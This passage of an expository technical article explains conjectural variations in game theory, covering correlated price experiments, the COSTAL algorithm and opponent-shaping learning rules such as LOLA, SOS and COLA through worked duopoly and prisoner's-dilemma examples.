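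Sellers can test prices at the same time without agreeing to do so. Light and Wang point out that platforms limit how often software can change prices, that many sellers use the same repricing tools, and that large sales events change many prices at once. They model shared software as a hidden state that makes all its users more likely to charge their test price. If the state is on half the time and raises each seller's chance of testing from 25% to 75%, seller 2 is testing in 62.5% of the periods when seller 1 tests and in 37.5% of the others. The difference, 0.25, is the conjecture in the last row of the table.

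When sellers see only their own prices, the conjecture of seller i about seller j is

A_ij = Cov(Z_i, Z_j) / Var(Z_i),

the slope from a regression of j's tests on i's tests. Seller 1 could therefore remove the bias by randomising its tests independently. The covariance would then be zero for seller 2 as well, so both would end up at the Nash equilibrium, and each one's revenue would fall from 0.800 to 0.694. Better experiments would make both sellers poorer.

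### Which rival prices a seller sees

If a seller observes a rival's price and includes it in the regression, its conjecture about that rival is zero. Its conjecture about an unobserved rival j becomes the part of j's tests that the seller's own tests predict after controlling for the prices it observes. If every seller sees every price, all conjectures are zero, and prices converge to the Nash equilibrium however closely the tests coincide.

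Between these extremes, tests that are all positively correlated can produce negative conjectures. Light and Wang give an example with three small sellers and one major seller. The correlation is 0.1 between the tests of any two small sellers, and about 0.447 between the tests of a small seller and the major seller. Suppose the small sellers watch only the major seller. The major seller's tests alone would produce a correlation of 0.447², or 0.2, between two small sellers, which is more than the actual 0.1. After allowing for the major seller, the small sellers' tests therefore tend to move in opposite directions, and the conjecture is (0.1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = −1/8.

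To see the effect on prices, let each of the four sell 1 − (own price) + 0.2 × (sum of the other three prices).

| What sellers observe | Small sellers' price | Major seller's price |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own prices | 0.796 | 0.853 |
| Small sellers watch the major one, which watches all | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| All prices (Nash) | 0.714 | 0.714 |

As players get more information, prices fall from above the Nash level to below it, then rise back to it. A regulator could not assume that making some prices easier to track would bring a market closer to Nash, or that correlated experiments always raise prices.

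Information can also raise or lower a single seller's revenue. In another of Light and Wang's examples, each of two sellers has demand 100 − 10 × (own price) + b × (rival's price). Seller 2 sees seller 1's price, but seller 1 doesn't see seller 2's. With b = 9 and a conjecture of 0.4, seller 1 earns 882, but would earn only 826 if it could see its rival's price. With b = 4 and a conjecture of 0.5, it earns 389.4 and would earn 390.6 if it could see the price.

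Seller 1's revenue is highest when its conjecture is b/20, the slope of seller 2's best response. This slope is 0.45 in the first case, where the mistaken conjecture of 0.4 is profitable, and 0.2 in the second, where 0.5 is too high. Possajennikov's tangency argument gives the same result for conjectures that spread by selection. Here the timing of the tests determines the conjecture, so nothing pushes it towards the profitable value. Light and Wang do not model sellers competing over whom to watch or when to test, because sellers would need to know a great deal about demand and their rivals' methods to choose well.

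### When prices converge, and what sellers have learned

Light and Wang prove convergence to a CVE under the following conditions:

- Each seller's revenue has a single peak along the line that its conjecture describes.
- The correlations between tests settle down as batches grow, and no observed price is an exact linear combination of the others.
- The estimated effect of a seller's own price on its sales stays negative by some minimum margin.
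- The tests shrink towards zero and become equal in size across sellers, while batches grow fast enough to keep sampling error small. Formally, δ√I/log(eI) must grow without limit, where I is the number of periods in a batch.
- If no current price changes by more than one unit, every seller's target changes by less than one unit, by a fixed margin.

The expected distance between the central prices and their limit then goes to zero. With suitable test sizes and batch lengths, the mean squared error after T periods shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so halving the typical error requires about sixteen times as many periods.

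The last condition is the most restrictive. With linear demand and no negative conjectures, it requires

Σ (1 + 3A_ij) b_ij < 2b_ii for each seller i,

where b_ii is the effect of the seller's own price on its sales, b_ij the effect of rival j's price, and the sum runs over all rivals. In the two-seller example the left side is 0.8(1 + 3ρ) and the right side is 2, so the condition holds at ρ = 0.25 and just fails at ρ = 0.5. In logit demand, a standard model of buyers choosing between products, it holds with zero conjectures and equal price sensitivities if no seller's market share reaches 60%.

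At ρ = 0.5 the CVE price is 1.25. Suppose the sellers start at 1.35 and 1.15. Apart from sampling error, seller 1's target is then 1.15 and seller 2's is 1.35. If both move all the way to their targets, they swap prices after every batch and never settle. If both move only halfway, they reach 1.25 after one batch, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Light and Wang also prove that when the condition fails, each seller still tends to raise its price when its marginal revenue under the conjecture is positive and to lower it when that marginal revenue is negative, unless it reaches a price limit.

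Convergence doesn't make the conjecture correct. At ρ = 0.25, seller 1 acts as though its rival would follow a quarter of any price increase. If seller 1 raised its price outside the common schedule, seller 2's price would not change within the batch. If seller 1 kept the higher price for many batches, seller 2 would raise its central price by 0.44 for each unit of the increase. The conjecture of 0.25 matches neither response. A seller that knew the true slope of its demand, −1, would charge 0.90 against a rival at 1.00 and earn 0.81 instead of 0.80.

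By running more experiments of the same kind, the sellers would only estimate the biased slope more precisely. They would have to test at different times or collect data on rivals' prices to remove the bias. Light and Wang's results are entirely theoretical and do not show to what extent tests coincide in real markets.

Pricing software can also produce conjectural outcomes through actual reactions. Light and Wang contrast their mechanism with Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), in which firms commit to pricing rules that respond to rivals' prices. If seller 2's software raises its price by 0.25 whenever seller 1 raises its price by 1, a conjecture of 0.25 is correct, and seller 1 can confirm it with a single unscheduled price change. If the conjecture came from coinciding experiments instead, seller 1 would learn from the same test that it was false.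 Data from an ordinary batch might look identical in the two cases.

### Learning responses before the game

Players can also learn before play begins how others respond. Morri and colleagues consider Stackelberg games in which several leaders act simultaneously and one follower sees their actions and plays a best response. Each leader has conjectures about the follower and the other leaders. In a conjectural Stackelberg equilibrium, every leader optimises given its conjectures, while the follower responds to what the leaders actually do.

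The COSTAL algorithm has two stages. In the first, it repeatedly draws random actions for all players, computes each player's best response to the others' draws, and adds noise. Each leader stores its own random action alongside the others' responses and fits a conjecture to these pairs by least squares. The conjecture can be a straight line, a polynomial or a neural network. In the second stage, the conjectures stay fixed, and each leader follows the gradient of its own payoff with its conjecture substituted for the others' actions. This payoff depends only on the leader's own action, so the leaders can compute their updates separately.

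Morri and colleagues prove that the second stage converges with probability one to a local conjectural Stackelberg equilibrium. They assume that the gradients are bounded and do not change too abruptly, and that the noise in them averages zero given the past. The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, so that the leaders can move any distance while the effect of the noise dies out. The theorem applies to any sufficiently smooth conjectures, even inaccurate ones.

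Because the training actions are random and independent, COSTAL avoids the bias that arises when firms test prices at the same time. But it learns how players respond when they take everyone else's action as fixed, and leaders who use conjectures don't respond that way. If both firms in the zero-cost duopoly trained this way, each would wrongly expect a Cournot response from the other, as the two would-be leaders do, and the second stage would not correct the error.

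The first numerical test is a "Leader's Dilemma". The follower moves to the midpoint between two leaders, and each leader loses from its own distance to the follower but gains from the other leader's distance to the follower. With the paper's parameters, both leaders earn zero if they stand together, and their payoffs peak at about 0.095 each when they stand about 1.27 apart. Ordinary gradient play ended with the leaders together. COSTAL kept them apart with positive payoffs, but not at the distance of a Stackelberg equilibrium.

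Morri and colleagues then return to Olsder's price-setting game and report that COSTAL always beat the Nash equilibrium. They also report that when both players used the algorithm simultaneously, player 1 did better than it would as a Stackelberg leader. Readers can check this by assuming that the players learn each other's straight-line best responses perfectly.

| Outcome in Olsder's game | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
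|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 20,000 | 6,700 |
| Stackelberg, player 1 leading | 21,500 | 11,600 |
| Both optimise against learned best responses | 22,200 | 11,600 |
| Consistent conjectures | 32,300 | 19,200 |

Player 1 learns a conjecture with slope 0.25 and player 2 learns one with slope 0.84, whereas the consistent slopes are 0.36 and 1.2. The players therefore miss most of the possible gain over the Nash equilibrium.

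Morri and colleagues say players reach this outcome without exchanging information, which they present as an advantage. That is true of the second stage, but the training data consist of the other players' best responses to random actions. In a real market, rivals would have to reveal those responses by playing them, and a rival that knew its responses were training data could gain by giving false ones.

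## How does a conjecture become a gradient-based learning rule?

Before play begins, COSTAL's leaders learn their conjectures from samples of how others respond. A player who knows the opponent's payoff function and how the opponent learns can instead calculate the expected response, and recalculate it at every step. Several machine-learning algorithms do this, and one part of the calculation is a conjectural variation.

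### Adding an expected response to gradient play

In gradient play, each player moves its action a small step in the direction that improves its own payoff. For player 1 the update is

x ← x + γ · ∂π₁/∂x,

where γ is the learning rate. Play comes to rest where both players' slopes are zero, which is the first-order condition for a Nash equilibrium.

Chasnov, Fiez and Ratliff, in *Opponent Anticipation via Conjectural Variations*, a short paper for a 2019 workshop, add the expected response of the other player:

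x ← x + γ · (∂π₁/∂x + r₁ · ∂π₁/∂y),

where r₁ is the slope of player 1's conjecture at the current actions. The bracket is the left-hand side of the first-order condition for a CVE, so the players stop moving only where that condition holds for both of them. Gradient play is the case r₁ = 0.

The paper also defines a stricter equilibrium with a second-order condition, so that no player can benefit, according to its own conjecture, from a small change in its action. At a CVE, a player can usually still gain from such a change if the other player's action stays fixed.

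### Three conjectures about a learning opponent

The framework leaves the conjecture open, and the workshop paper proposes three families.

**Implicit conjectures** assume that the opponent is always at its best response, where ∂π₂/∂y = 0. If x changes, y has to change by just enough to keep that slope at zero. The implicit function theorem turns this into

r₁ = −(∂²π₂/∂x∂y) / (∂²π₂/∂y²).

In the zero-cost duopoly, where the price is 1 − x − y, the slope is −(−1)/(−2) = −1/2, which is the slope of the Cournot best response. If only firm 1 learns this way and firm 2 uses gradient play, they settle at the Stackelberg outputs of 1/2 and 1/4.

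**Gradient conjectures** assume that the opponent takes one step of gradient play. Player 1 expects y to become y + α · ∂π₂/∂y, where α is the look-ahead rate, the learning rate that player 1 attributes to its opponent. Differentiating with respect to x gives

r₁ = α · ∂²π₂/∂x∂y,

which is −α in the duopoly.

Under a **fast conjecture**, the learner assumes that the opponent will move by a given amount v, from y to y + v. The slope of this conjecture is zero because v does not depend on x. The learner evaluates its own gradient at the opponent's expected position, which adds approximately v · ∂²π₁/∂x∂y to the gradient.

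The signs need care when players minimise costs. An opponent with cost f₂ is expected to move by −α · ∂f₂/∂y, so a player with a gradient conjecture descends along

∂f₁/∂x − α · (∂²f₂/∂x∂y) · (∂f₁/∂y).

The paper's table of algorithms has this minus sign, but its main text has a plus sign. The table's caption also gives the wrong direction for the opponent's step in LookAhead, described below.

Gradient and implicit conjectures are closely related. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) point out in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* that replacing the look-ahead rate with the step size of Newton's method turns a gradient conjecture into the Stackelberg leader's update. Newton's method reaches the optimum of a quadratic payoff in one step. In the duopoly, the Newton step size is 1/2, so a look-ahead rate of 1/2 gives the full Cournot response.

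A smaller look-ahead rate captures only the start of that response. Suppose firm 2 uses gradient play with a learning rate of 0.1, and firm 1 permanently raises its output by one unit. Firm 2's output is lower by 0.1 after one step, 0.18 after two and 0.244 after three, and the reduction approaches 0.5. A gradient conjecture with α = 0.1 therefore matches the reduction after one step but underestimates the total reduction after every later step.

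### The two terms in LOLA

The best-known algorithm of this kind is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, presented at a conference in 2018. A LOLA player does not maximise its payoff at the opponent's current action. It maximises its payoff after the opponent has taken one predicted gradient step. Write that step as

Δ = α · ∂π₂/∂y.

For a small step, player 1's payoff after it is approximately π₁ + Δ · ∂π₁/∂y. Both factors in the second part depend on x, so the product rule gives three terms:

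∂π₁/∂x + Δ · ∂²π₁/∂x∂y + (∂Δ/∂x) · ∂π₁/∂y.

The first term is the ordinary slope from gradient play. The second, the *prediction term*, adjusts for where the opponent is about to move. The third, the *influence term*, accounts for how a change in x would alter the opponent's step and how much that is worth to player 1.

For example, suppose each firm in the duopoly produces 0.25, so that together they produce the monopoly output, and α is 0.1. Firm 1's ordinary slope is 0.25. Firm 1 predicts that firm 2 will expand by 0.025, which would lower the price, so the prediction term is −0.025. But each extra unit from firm 1 would make firm 2 expand by 0.1 less, and each unit less from firm 2 raises firm 1's profit by 0.25. The influence term is therefore +0.025, which happens to cancel the prediction term at these outputs.

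Only the influence term contains a conjectural variation, because its first factor, ∂Δ/∂x, is the slope of a gradient conjecture. The prediction term is a fast conjecture with v = Δ. It concerns the level of the opponent's action and would remain even if player 1 believed it had no influence on the opponent.

The 2018 rule uses only the ordinary slope and the influence term. Foerster and colleagues drop the prediction term and leave its effect to later work because they are interested in shaping the opponent's learning. So the original LOLA is exactly gradient play with a gradient conjecture. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) restores the prediction term, and "LOLA" in later papers often refers to this full version. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) calls the prediction term "anticipate"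 and the influence term "shape".

LOLA lacks the practical advantage that Tidball saw in conjectures, because a player needs the opponent's payoff function to compute either term. It also assumes that the opponent uses plain gradient play, which is false when both players use LOLA. The next section covers learners whose models of each other are correct.

### LookAhead and Stable Opponent Shaping

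LookAhead keeps the prediction term and drops the influence term. Zhang and Lesser introduced it in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (2010), eight years before LOLA, though the name came later. They studied two-player, two-action games in which each player learns a probability of choosing its first action. Earlier work had shown that under gradient play with tiny steps, the players' average payoffs approach those of a Nash equilibrium, but their strategies may circle forever. Zhang and Lesser prove that the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium if one player uses the prediction and the other uses either the prediction or plain gradient play, provided that neither predicts too far ahead.

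A simple zero-sum game shows why prediction stops the circling. Player 1 chooses x to minimise xy, player 2 chooses y to minimise −xy, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). Under gradient play with a learning rate of α = 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% at every step. If player 1 looks ahead, it predicts that y will become y + αx, so it uses y + αx as its gradient instead of y. The extra αx pulls x towards zero, and player 2's prediction likewise pulls y towards zero. When both players look ahead, the squared distance shrinks by about 1% at every step.

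The influence term also equals αx in this game, so the original LOLA and LookAhead are the same rule. In any zero-sum game, the influence term changes the path to an interior Nash equilibrium but not the equilibrium's location. The term is zero at the equilibrium because player 2 cannot gain by changing y there, so changing y does not affect player 1 either.

In other games the influence term can push players away from an equilibrium they have already reached. Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) addresses this by multiplying the influence term by a factor p between 0 and 1, recalculated at each step. With p = 0 the rule is LookAhead, and with p = 1 it is full LOLA. Letcher and colleagues choose p so that the combined step never points against LookAhead's step, and so that p shrinks towards zero as the players' ordinary slopes do. They prove that, with small enough steps, SOS can converge only to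 points where every player's ordinary slope is zero. If players start near a stable point of this kind, both SOS and LookAhead converge to it.

The two terms are easy to confuse. *Competitive Gradient Descent* states that the simplest version of its algorithm coincides with LOLA. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) proves that this version coincides with LookAhead instead, so it has no influence term.

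### Gradient learners in the zero-cost duopoly

In the duopoly, firm 1's ordinary slope is 1 − 2x − y, its prediction term is −α(1 − x − 2y) and its influence term is +αx. If both firms use the same rule, setting the sum of that rule's terms to zero with y = x gives the output at which they stop adjusting.

| Learning rule | Terms added to the ordinary slope | Output of each firm at rest | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
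|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | none | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| LookAhead | prediction | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Stable Opponent Shaping | prediction, scaled influence | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Original LOLA | influence | 1/(3 − α) | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| Full LOLA | prediction and influence | (1 − α)/(3 − 4α) | 0.346 | 0.500 |

At the Cournot outcome, neither firm wants to change its output, so each correctly predicts that the other will stay put, and LookAhead leaves the outcome in place. LookAhead only changes how fast the firms get there. With small steps, the difference between their outputs shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + α instead of 1, while their total output approaches its resting value at a rate proportional to 3(1 − α) instead of 3.

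The influence term is positive at the Cournot outcome. Each firm calculates that expanding will make its rival cut back, so both expand, and the original LOLA reaches the CVE with a conjecture of −α. Once both firms are above the Cournot level, each also predicts that the other is about to cut output, which in full LOLA encourages both to expand a little more. At α = 0.1, each firm forecasts that its rival will produce 0.342, but the rival stays at 0.346 because it makes the same forecast.

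This error in levels becomes serious at α = 0.5, where the predicted step moves the rival the full distance to its Cournot response. Two firms using full LOLA then make the same mistake as the two would-be leaders in the second section, and the price falls to zero. The original LOLA has the same conjectured slope of −1/2 but takes the rival's actual output as given, so each firm produces 2/5, as the would-be leaders do once they correct their levels.

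Letcher and colleagues designed a game to expose the same behaviour. Two riders sit facing opposite directions on a tandem and pedal with forces x and y. The first has the cost (x + y)² − 2x and the second (x + y)² − 2y, so both want the forces to cancel, but each would prefer to pedal forwards. Under gradient play x + y settles at 1, and the riders' average cost is 0. Under full LOLA it settles at (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α), which is 1.33 for α = 0.1, and the average cost rises to 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant", since each rider pushes harder in the belief that the other will give way. SOS avoided it in 300 runs.

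Hutter found that LOLA exploits SOS when the two play each other at the tandem game. Two people each choosing between these algorithms would therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which LOLA is the better choice against either algorithm but both people do worse if both choose LOLA than if both choose SOS.

### LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

LOLA became known for the opposite result in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the version Foerster and colleagues use, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. The discount factor is 0.96.

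Each learner has a policy made up of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learners play a whole repeated game with fixed policies and then update them. Possible policies include always defecting and tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move. The repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which both players always defect and another in which both play tit-for-tat.

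Across 50 training runs with exact derivatives, pairs using gradient play ended with an average reward of −1.98 per round, close to the reward for constant defection. Pairs using LOLA averaged −1.06, close to the reward for constant cooperation. The paper reports an 81.0% probability of playing tit-for-tat for LOLA and 20.8% for gradient play. The 20.8% figure cannot be the share of runs in which both players ended with tit-for-tat, because the average reward would then have been at least −1.79.

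The same paper mixes the two algorithms. Its results appear below, next to the duopoly profits for α = 0.1. Both are for the original LOLA.

| Own rule | Opponent's rule | Own profit in the duopoly | Own reward in the repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | Gradient play | 0.1111 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Gradient play | 0.1148 | −1.28 |
| Gradient play | LOLA | 0.1033 | −1.54 |
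| LOLA | LOLA | 0.1070 | −1.04 |

In both games, a player does better with LOLA whichever rule the opponent uses. When both players switch to LOLA, they end up worse off in the duopoly, as in Dixon and Somma's model of evolving conjectures, but better off in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a gradient player gains when its opponent uses LOLA.

Foerster and colleagues also tested a second-order LOLA, which assumes that its opponent is an ordinary LOLA learner. Against such an opponent it earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 that ordinary LOLA earns. They take this as an encouraging sign that there would be no arms race of ever more elaborate models, though the evidence is one comparison in one game.

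### Why the same rule competes in one game and cooperates in the other

The influence term moves a player in the direction that makes the opponent's next step more helpful to that player. Whether this also helps the opponent depends on the game.

In any symmetric game with one action per player, a small move in the direction of LOLA's influence term benefits the opponent if the conjectured slope r is positive and harms the opponent if r is negative. Whether the opponent gained or lost also depended on the sign of r for the price-setting and quantity-setting firms of the second section. In the quantity-setting duopoly r is −α, so each firm harms the other by trying to influence it.

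When firms set prices, r is positive and LOLA softens competition. In the earlier example, where each firm sells 1 − (own price) + 0.8 × (rival's price), the slope r is 0.8α. With α = 0.1, two firms using the original LOLA each charge 0.88 instead of the Nash price of 0.83, and each earns 0.73 instead of 0.69.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, r is zero. With Foerster and colleagues' payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the players learn only a probability of cooperating, player 1 cannot change how much player 2 gains by defecting. The influence term is therefore zero, and LOLA players defect as other players do.

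Repetition matters because a policy can then include a response. Suppose that player 2 cooperates with probability y in every round, while player 1 cooperates with probability q after player 2 has cooperated and with probability s after it has defected. Ignoring discounting and the first round, the payoffs per round are

player 1: −2 − [s + (q − s)y] + 2y
player 2: −2 − y + 2[s + (q − s)y].

Player 2's slope is 2(q − s) − 1, so gradient play moves Player 2 towards cooperation if q exceeds s by more than 1/2. Player 1 can cause this by raising q or lowering s. Suppose all three probabilities start at 1/2. Player 1's ordinary slope is −1/2 for both q and s, because cooperating lowers its payoff whatever prompts it. The influence term adds 4α to the slope for q and −4α to the slope for s.

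So s always falls at first, but q rises only if the look-ahead rate α is above 1/8. Player 1 then starts to reward cooperation and punish defection, as tit-for-tat does. If α is below 1/8, both probabilities fall and player 1 moves toward constant defection.

The experiments show the same dependence on the look-ahead rate. Willi and colleagues found that at a low rate, every algorithm they tested ended in mutual defection in the repeated game. Hutter varied the rate in a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player can predict the other's move and respond to it, so policies again include responses. LOLA players defected when the look-ahead rate was far below the actual learning rate. They cooperated almost always when it was about three times the learning rate, and less reliably at higher rates.

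The example covers only the start of learning. Once player 2 cooperates often, rewarding it significantly lowers player 1's own payoff, and player 1 may do better by rewarding it less. This may be how LOLA gets −1.28 against a gradient player that gets −1.54. If player 2 has also learned to reciprocate, player 1 loses player 2's cooperation by withdrawing the reward.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Letcher and colleagues found that Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) learns tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA, while LookAhead mostly defects. Since SOS can settle only where the ordinary slopes are zero, its influence term seems to act mainly by leading the players towards one equilibrium of the repeated game instead of another. The duopoly has only one Nash equilibrium, the Cournot outcome. SOS returns to it, whereas a permanent influence term can only move the firms away from it.

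Influence may also be necessary to keep cooperation going. Hutter started gradient players close to a policy that cooperates when it predicts cooperation. Their cooperation began to break down after a few hundred steps, whereas cooperation between LOLA players lasted for all 1,000. Against an opponent that almost always reciprocates, unconditional cooperation does slightly better than a conditional policy because it never sets off retaliation. Gradient players therefore drift towards it and lose their protection against defectors. A LOLA player takes into account that unconditional cooperation would invite the opponent to defect.

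The game of chicken is more like the duopoly. Two drivers head towards each other, and each prefers to go straight while the other swerves. The more likely one driver is to go straight, the more the other gains by swerving, so r is negative. Hutter found that LOLA players with a high look-ahead rate can both go straight, each expecting to force the other to swerve. They used the approximate version of the rule, which treats the predicted step as small. The approximate version of SOS also failed this way, because at a high look-ahead rate the prediction term itself implies that the opponent is about to swerve.

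### Estimating influence in larger games

The results so far use exact derivatives, which require a formula for each player's long-run payoff. Foerster and colleagues also estimate the derivatives from sampled play. With these estimates, the average reward in the repeated prisoner's dilemma falls only slightly, from −1.06 to −1.17.

In a test of this version, a red and a blue player, each controlled by a neural network, collected coloured coins on a grid. Taking any coin earned a player one point, but if the coin was the other player's colour, the other player lost two points. Ordinary gradient learners took every coin they could. About 80% of the coins LOLA players took were their own colour. That figure fell to about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's policy from its behaviour instead of reading its parameters directly.

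*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists three weaknesses of LOLA: it requires knowledge of how the opponent learns, its estimates of second derivatives are noisy, and it accounts for only the opponent's next step. The paper contrasts LOLA with Model-Free Opponent Shaping, a 2022 method that treats the opponent's whole course of learning as a task to be learned by trial and error. In the duopoly, a firm using this method could learn that a lasting increase in its output eventually lowers its rival's output by half as much, whereas LOLA with α = 0.1 accounts only for the initial reduction, which is a tenth of the increase.

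A more recent method, Advantage Alignment, needs no derivative of the opponent's learning step. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its formula, which adds a term to how strongly a player reinforces each of its actions. This term multiplies how well the player's own past actions have turned out for it, with recent ones counting more, by how good the present action is for the opponent. A player whose past actions have turned out well therefore learns to favour actions that help the opponent, and one whose past actions have turned out badly learns to avoid them. The formula builds in the reciprocity that LOLA's players have to discover through the influence term.

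## What happens when learners model each other correctly?

A LOLA learner predicts that its opponent will take one step of plain gradient play. If both players use LOLA, both predictions are wrong. Letcher (2018), in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, suggested that this mistake is partly why LOLA players push each other away from equilibria. Willi and colleagues tested this by working out what learners do when each models the other correctly. These learners still leave equilibria, and the theory of conjectural variations explains why.

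### Assuming a smarter opponent

One remedy is to assume that the opponent is more sophisticated. Call gradient play order 0 and LOLA order 1. A learner of order 2 assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, a learner of order 3 assumes an opponent of order 2, and so on. Let u₂ⁿ(x, y) be the step that player 2 takes at order n. Player 1's step at the next order is then

u₁ⁿ⁺¹ = α · ∂/∂x [π₁(x, y + u₂ⁿ(x, y))].

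Willi and colleagues call this family higher-order LOLA (HOLA). They keep both the prediction and influence terms, and use the same value α for the learning rate and the look-ahead rate.

Two players of the same order are always wrong about each other, because each assumes the other is one order below. But the error can shrink. In the zero-cost duopoly with α = 0.1, the firms converge to the following values.

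| Order of both firms | Slope each expects in the rival's step | Step each expects from the rival at rest | Output of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (gradient play) | 0 | 0 | 0.3333 |
| 1 (LOLA) | −0.1 | −0.0038 | 0.3462 |
| 2 | −0.08 | +0.0011 | 0.3421 |
| 3 | −0.082 | −0.0002 | 0.3428 |
| Limit | −0.0816 | 0 | 0.3427 |

Once outputs stop changing, the rival's true step is zero in every row. In the limit, each firm correctly forecasts a step of zero, but output does not return to the Cournot level of 0.3333.

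A correct model of the opponent does not guarantee a higher payoff either. Foerster and colleagues matched second-order LOLA with ordinary LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The second-order learner modelled its opponent correctly but got a lower reward than an ordinary LOLA learner would have. Its opponent's reward also fell, from −1.04 to −1.14.

### The consistency equations

Willi and colleagues define consistency without reference to orders. Two update rules u₁ and u₂ are consistent if, for all actions x and y,

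u₁(x, y) = α · ∂/∂x [π₁(x, y + u₂(x, y))] and
u₂(x, y) = α · ∂/∂y [π₂(x + u₁(x, y), y)].

Each player's step is then the LOLA response to the other player's actual step. If the higher-order LOLA updates and their derivatives both converge, the limit provably satisfies both equations.

The orders do not always converge. In the Tandem game of the previous section, where the riders pedal with forces x and y, the step at order n and look-ahead rate 1 is

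2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y).

If the forces add up to 1, gradient learners stay where they are, but first-order LOLA riders each add 4 to their force, second-order riders add 12, and third-order riders add 28. The recursion behind this formula converges for rates below 3/8, but at a rate of 0.5 it alternates between two rules.

Consistent LOLA, or COLA, solves the equations directly. Two neural networks take both players' current actions as input, and each returns one player's step. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the consistency loss, which is the squared difference between the two sides of the equations, averaged over randomly drawn actions. The trained networks serve as the players' update rules. COLA requires only second derivatives, whereas each further order of LOLA requires a higher derivative. For the Tandem game, the networks had one layer of eight nodes and were trained for 120,000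 steps.

| Look-ahead rate | Loss of LOLA | Loss at order 2 | Loss at order 6 | Loss of COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.000002 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 2.05 | 0.66 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.5 | 12.81 | 14.05 | 12.35 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 1.0 | 128 | 512 | 131,072 | below 10⁻¹³ |

The paper labels the third column of this table "order 3", but at rate 1 its formula gives a loss of 2,048 for order 3 and 512 for order 2.

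### Stable fixed points

To judge whether consistency cures LOLA's habit of leaving equilibria, Willi and colleagues ask whether consistent rules preserve stable fixed points. Letcher and colleagues define a fixed point as a combination of actions at which every player's ordinary slope is zero, so that gradient play stays there. Stability depends on how the slopes change nearby. If the players minimise costs C₁ and C₂, collect the second derivatives in a matrix H:

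first row: ∂²C₁/∂x², ∂²C₁/∂x∂y
second row: ∂²C₂/∂x∂y, ∂²C₂/∂y².

The fixed point is stable if vᵀHv ≥ 0 for every displacement v. Gradient play responds to a small displacement v with a step of about −αHv, so the condition means this step never points away from the fixed point.

Letcher and colleagues prefer this concept to Nash equilibrium because some Nash equilibria are poor targets for learning. If both players have the cost xy, then (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium because neither can change the cost while the other plays zero. But both could lower their costs without limit by moving in opposite directions. (0, 0) fails the stability test because vᵀHv is negative in those directions.

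In the Tandem game, every pair of forces that adds up to 1 is a stable fixed point. With α = 1, Willi and colleagues find two consistent rules, each the same for both riders:

u = 1 − (x + y)/2 and u = −2 − 2(x + y).

Under the first rule, the total force jumps to 2 in one step and stays there, which raises the riders' average cost from 0 to 2. Under the second, play can stay still only at a total of −1, and each step triples the distance from that total. Neither rule preserves any stable fixed point. The paper also proves that no linear consistent rule preserves more than one of these points, whatever the look-ahead rate.

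Having two solutions creates a further difficulty because consistency is a property of a pair of rules. If one rider adopted the first rule and the other the second, each rider's rule would satisfy the equations, but each would mispredict the other. This problem did not arise in the experiments because separate COLA training runs produced similar rules. COLA also settled in the Tandem game at rate 1, so it presumably learned the first rule.

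The Tandem game is unusual in having a whole line of fixed points. Its H is not invertible, although Letcher and colleagues assume invertibility in their convergence results. This does not cause the failure, which also occurs in the duopoly. The Cournot outcome is a stable fixed point of the duopoly with an invertible H, yet when two firms start from it and use the consistent rule with α = 0.1, each increases its output by 0.0025 in the first step.

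### The error that consistency leaves in place

Letcher identified two errors in LOLA. First, a LOLA learner assumes that its opponent is a plain gradient learner. Second, it chooses its new action as if the opponent's current step would respond to that action, when the response comes one step later. Both players calculate their steps from the current actions, so neither step can depend on the action the other is about to choose.

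Consistency corrects only the first error, while LookAhead, which has no influence term, corrects only the second. The two corrections have different effects in the Tandem game with α = 0.1.

| Rule used by both riders | Model of opponent's step | Expects an immediate response | Total force at rest | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LOLA | Gradient play | Yes | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Consistent rule | Correct | Yes | 1.17 | 0.20 |
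| LookAhead | Gradient play | No | 1.00 | 0 |

Under the consistent rule, the average cost at rest is exactly 2α, so the harm disappears only as the look-ahead rate α goes to zero. Letcher's example is a similar game with α = 0.05, where the players can each have a cost of 0. First-order LOLA raises the cost to about 3, and second-order LOLA raises it to about 2.4. Higher orders bring no improvement over second-order LOLA, since the cost approaches about 2.5 as the order increases.

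Letcher also considers a learner that expects its opponent to take a LOLA step but does not try to influence that step. Two such learners can leave a Nash equilibrium and both benefit. At the Cournot outcome with α = 0.1, each firm expects the other to expand by 0.0033, as a LOLA learner would, and therefore cuts its own output slightly. Both firms' profits rise, although both forecasts are wrong. Letcher proves that if the matrices of cross-derivatives are invertible and the learning rate is small enough, the first step such learners take away from a Nash equilibrium lowers both players' costs.

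### Consistent updates at rest are conjectural variations equilibria

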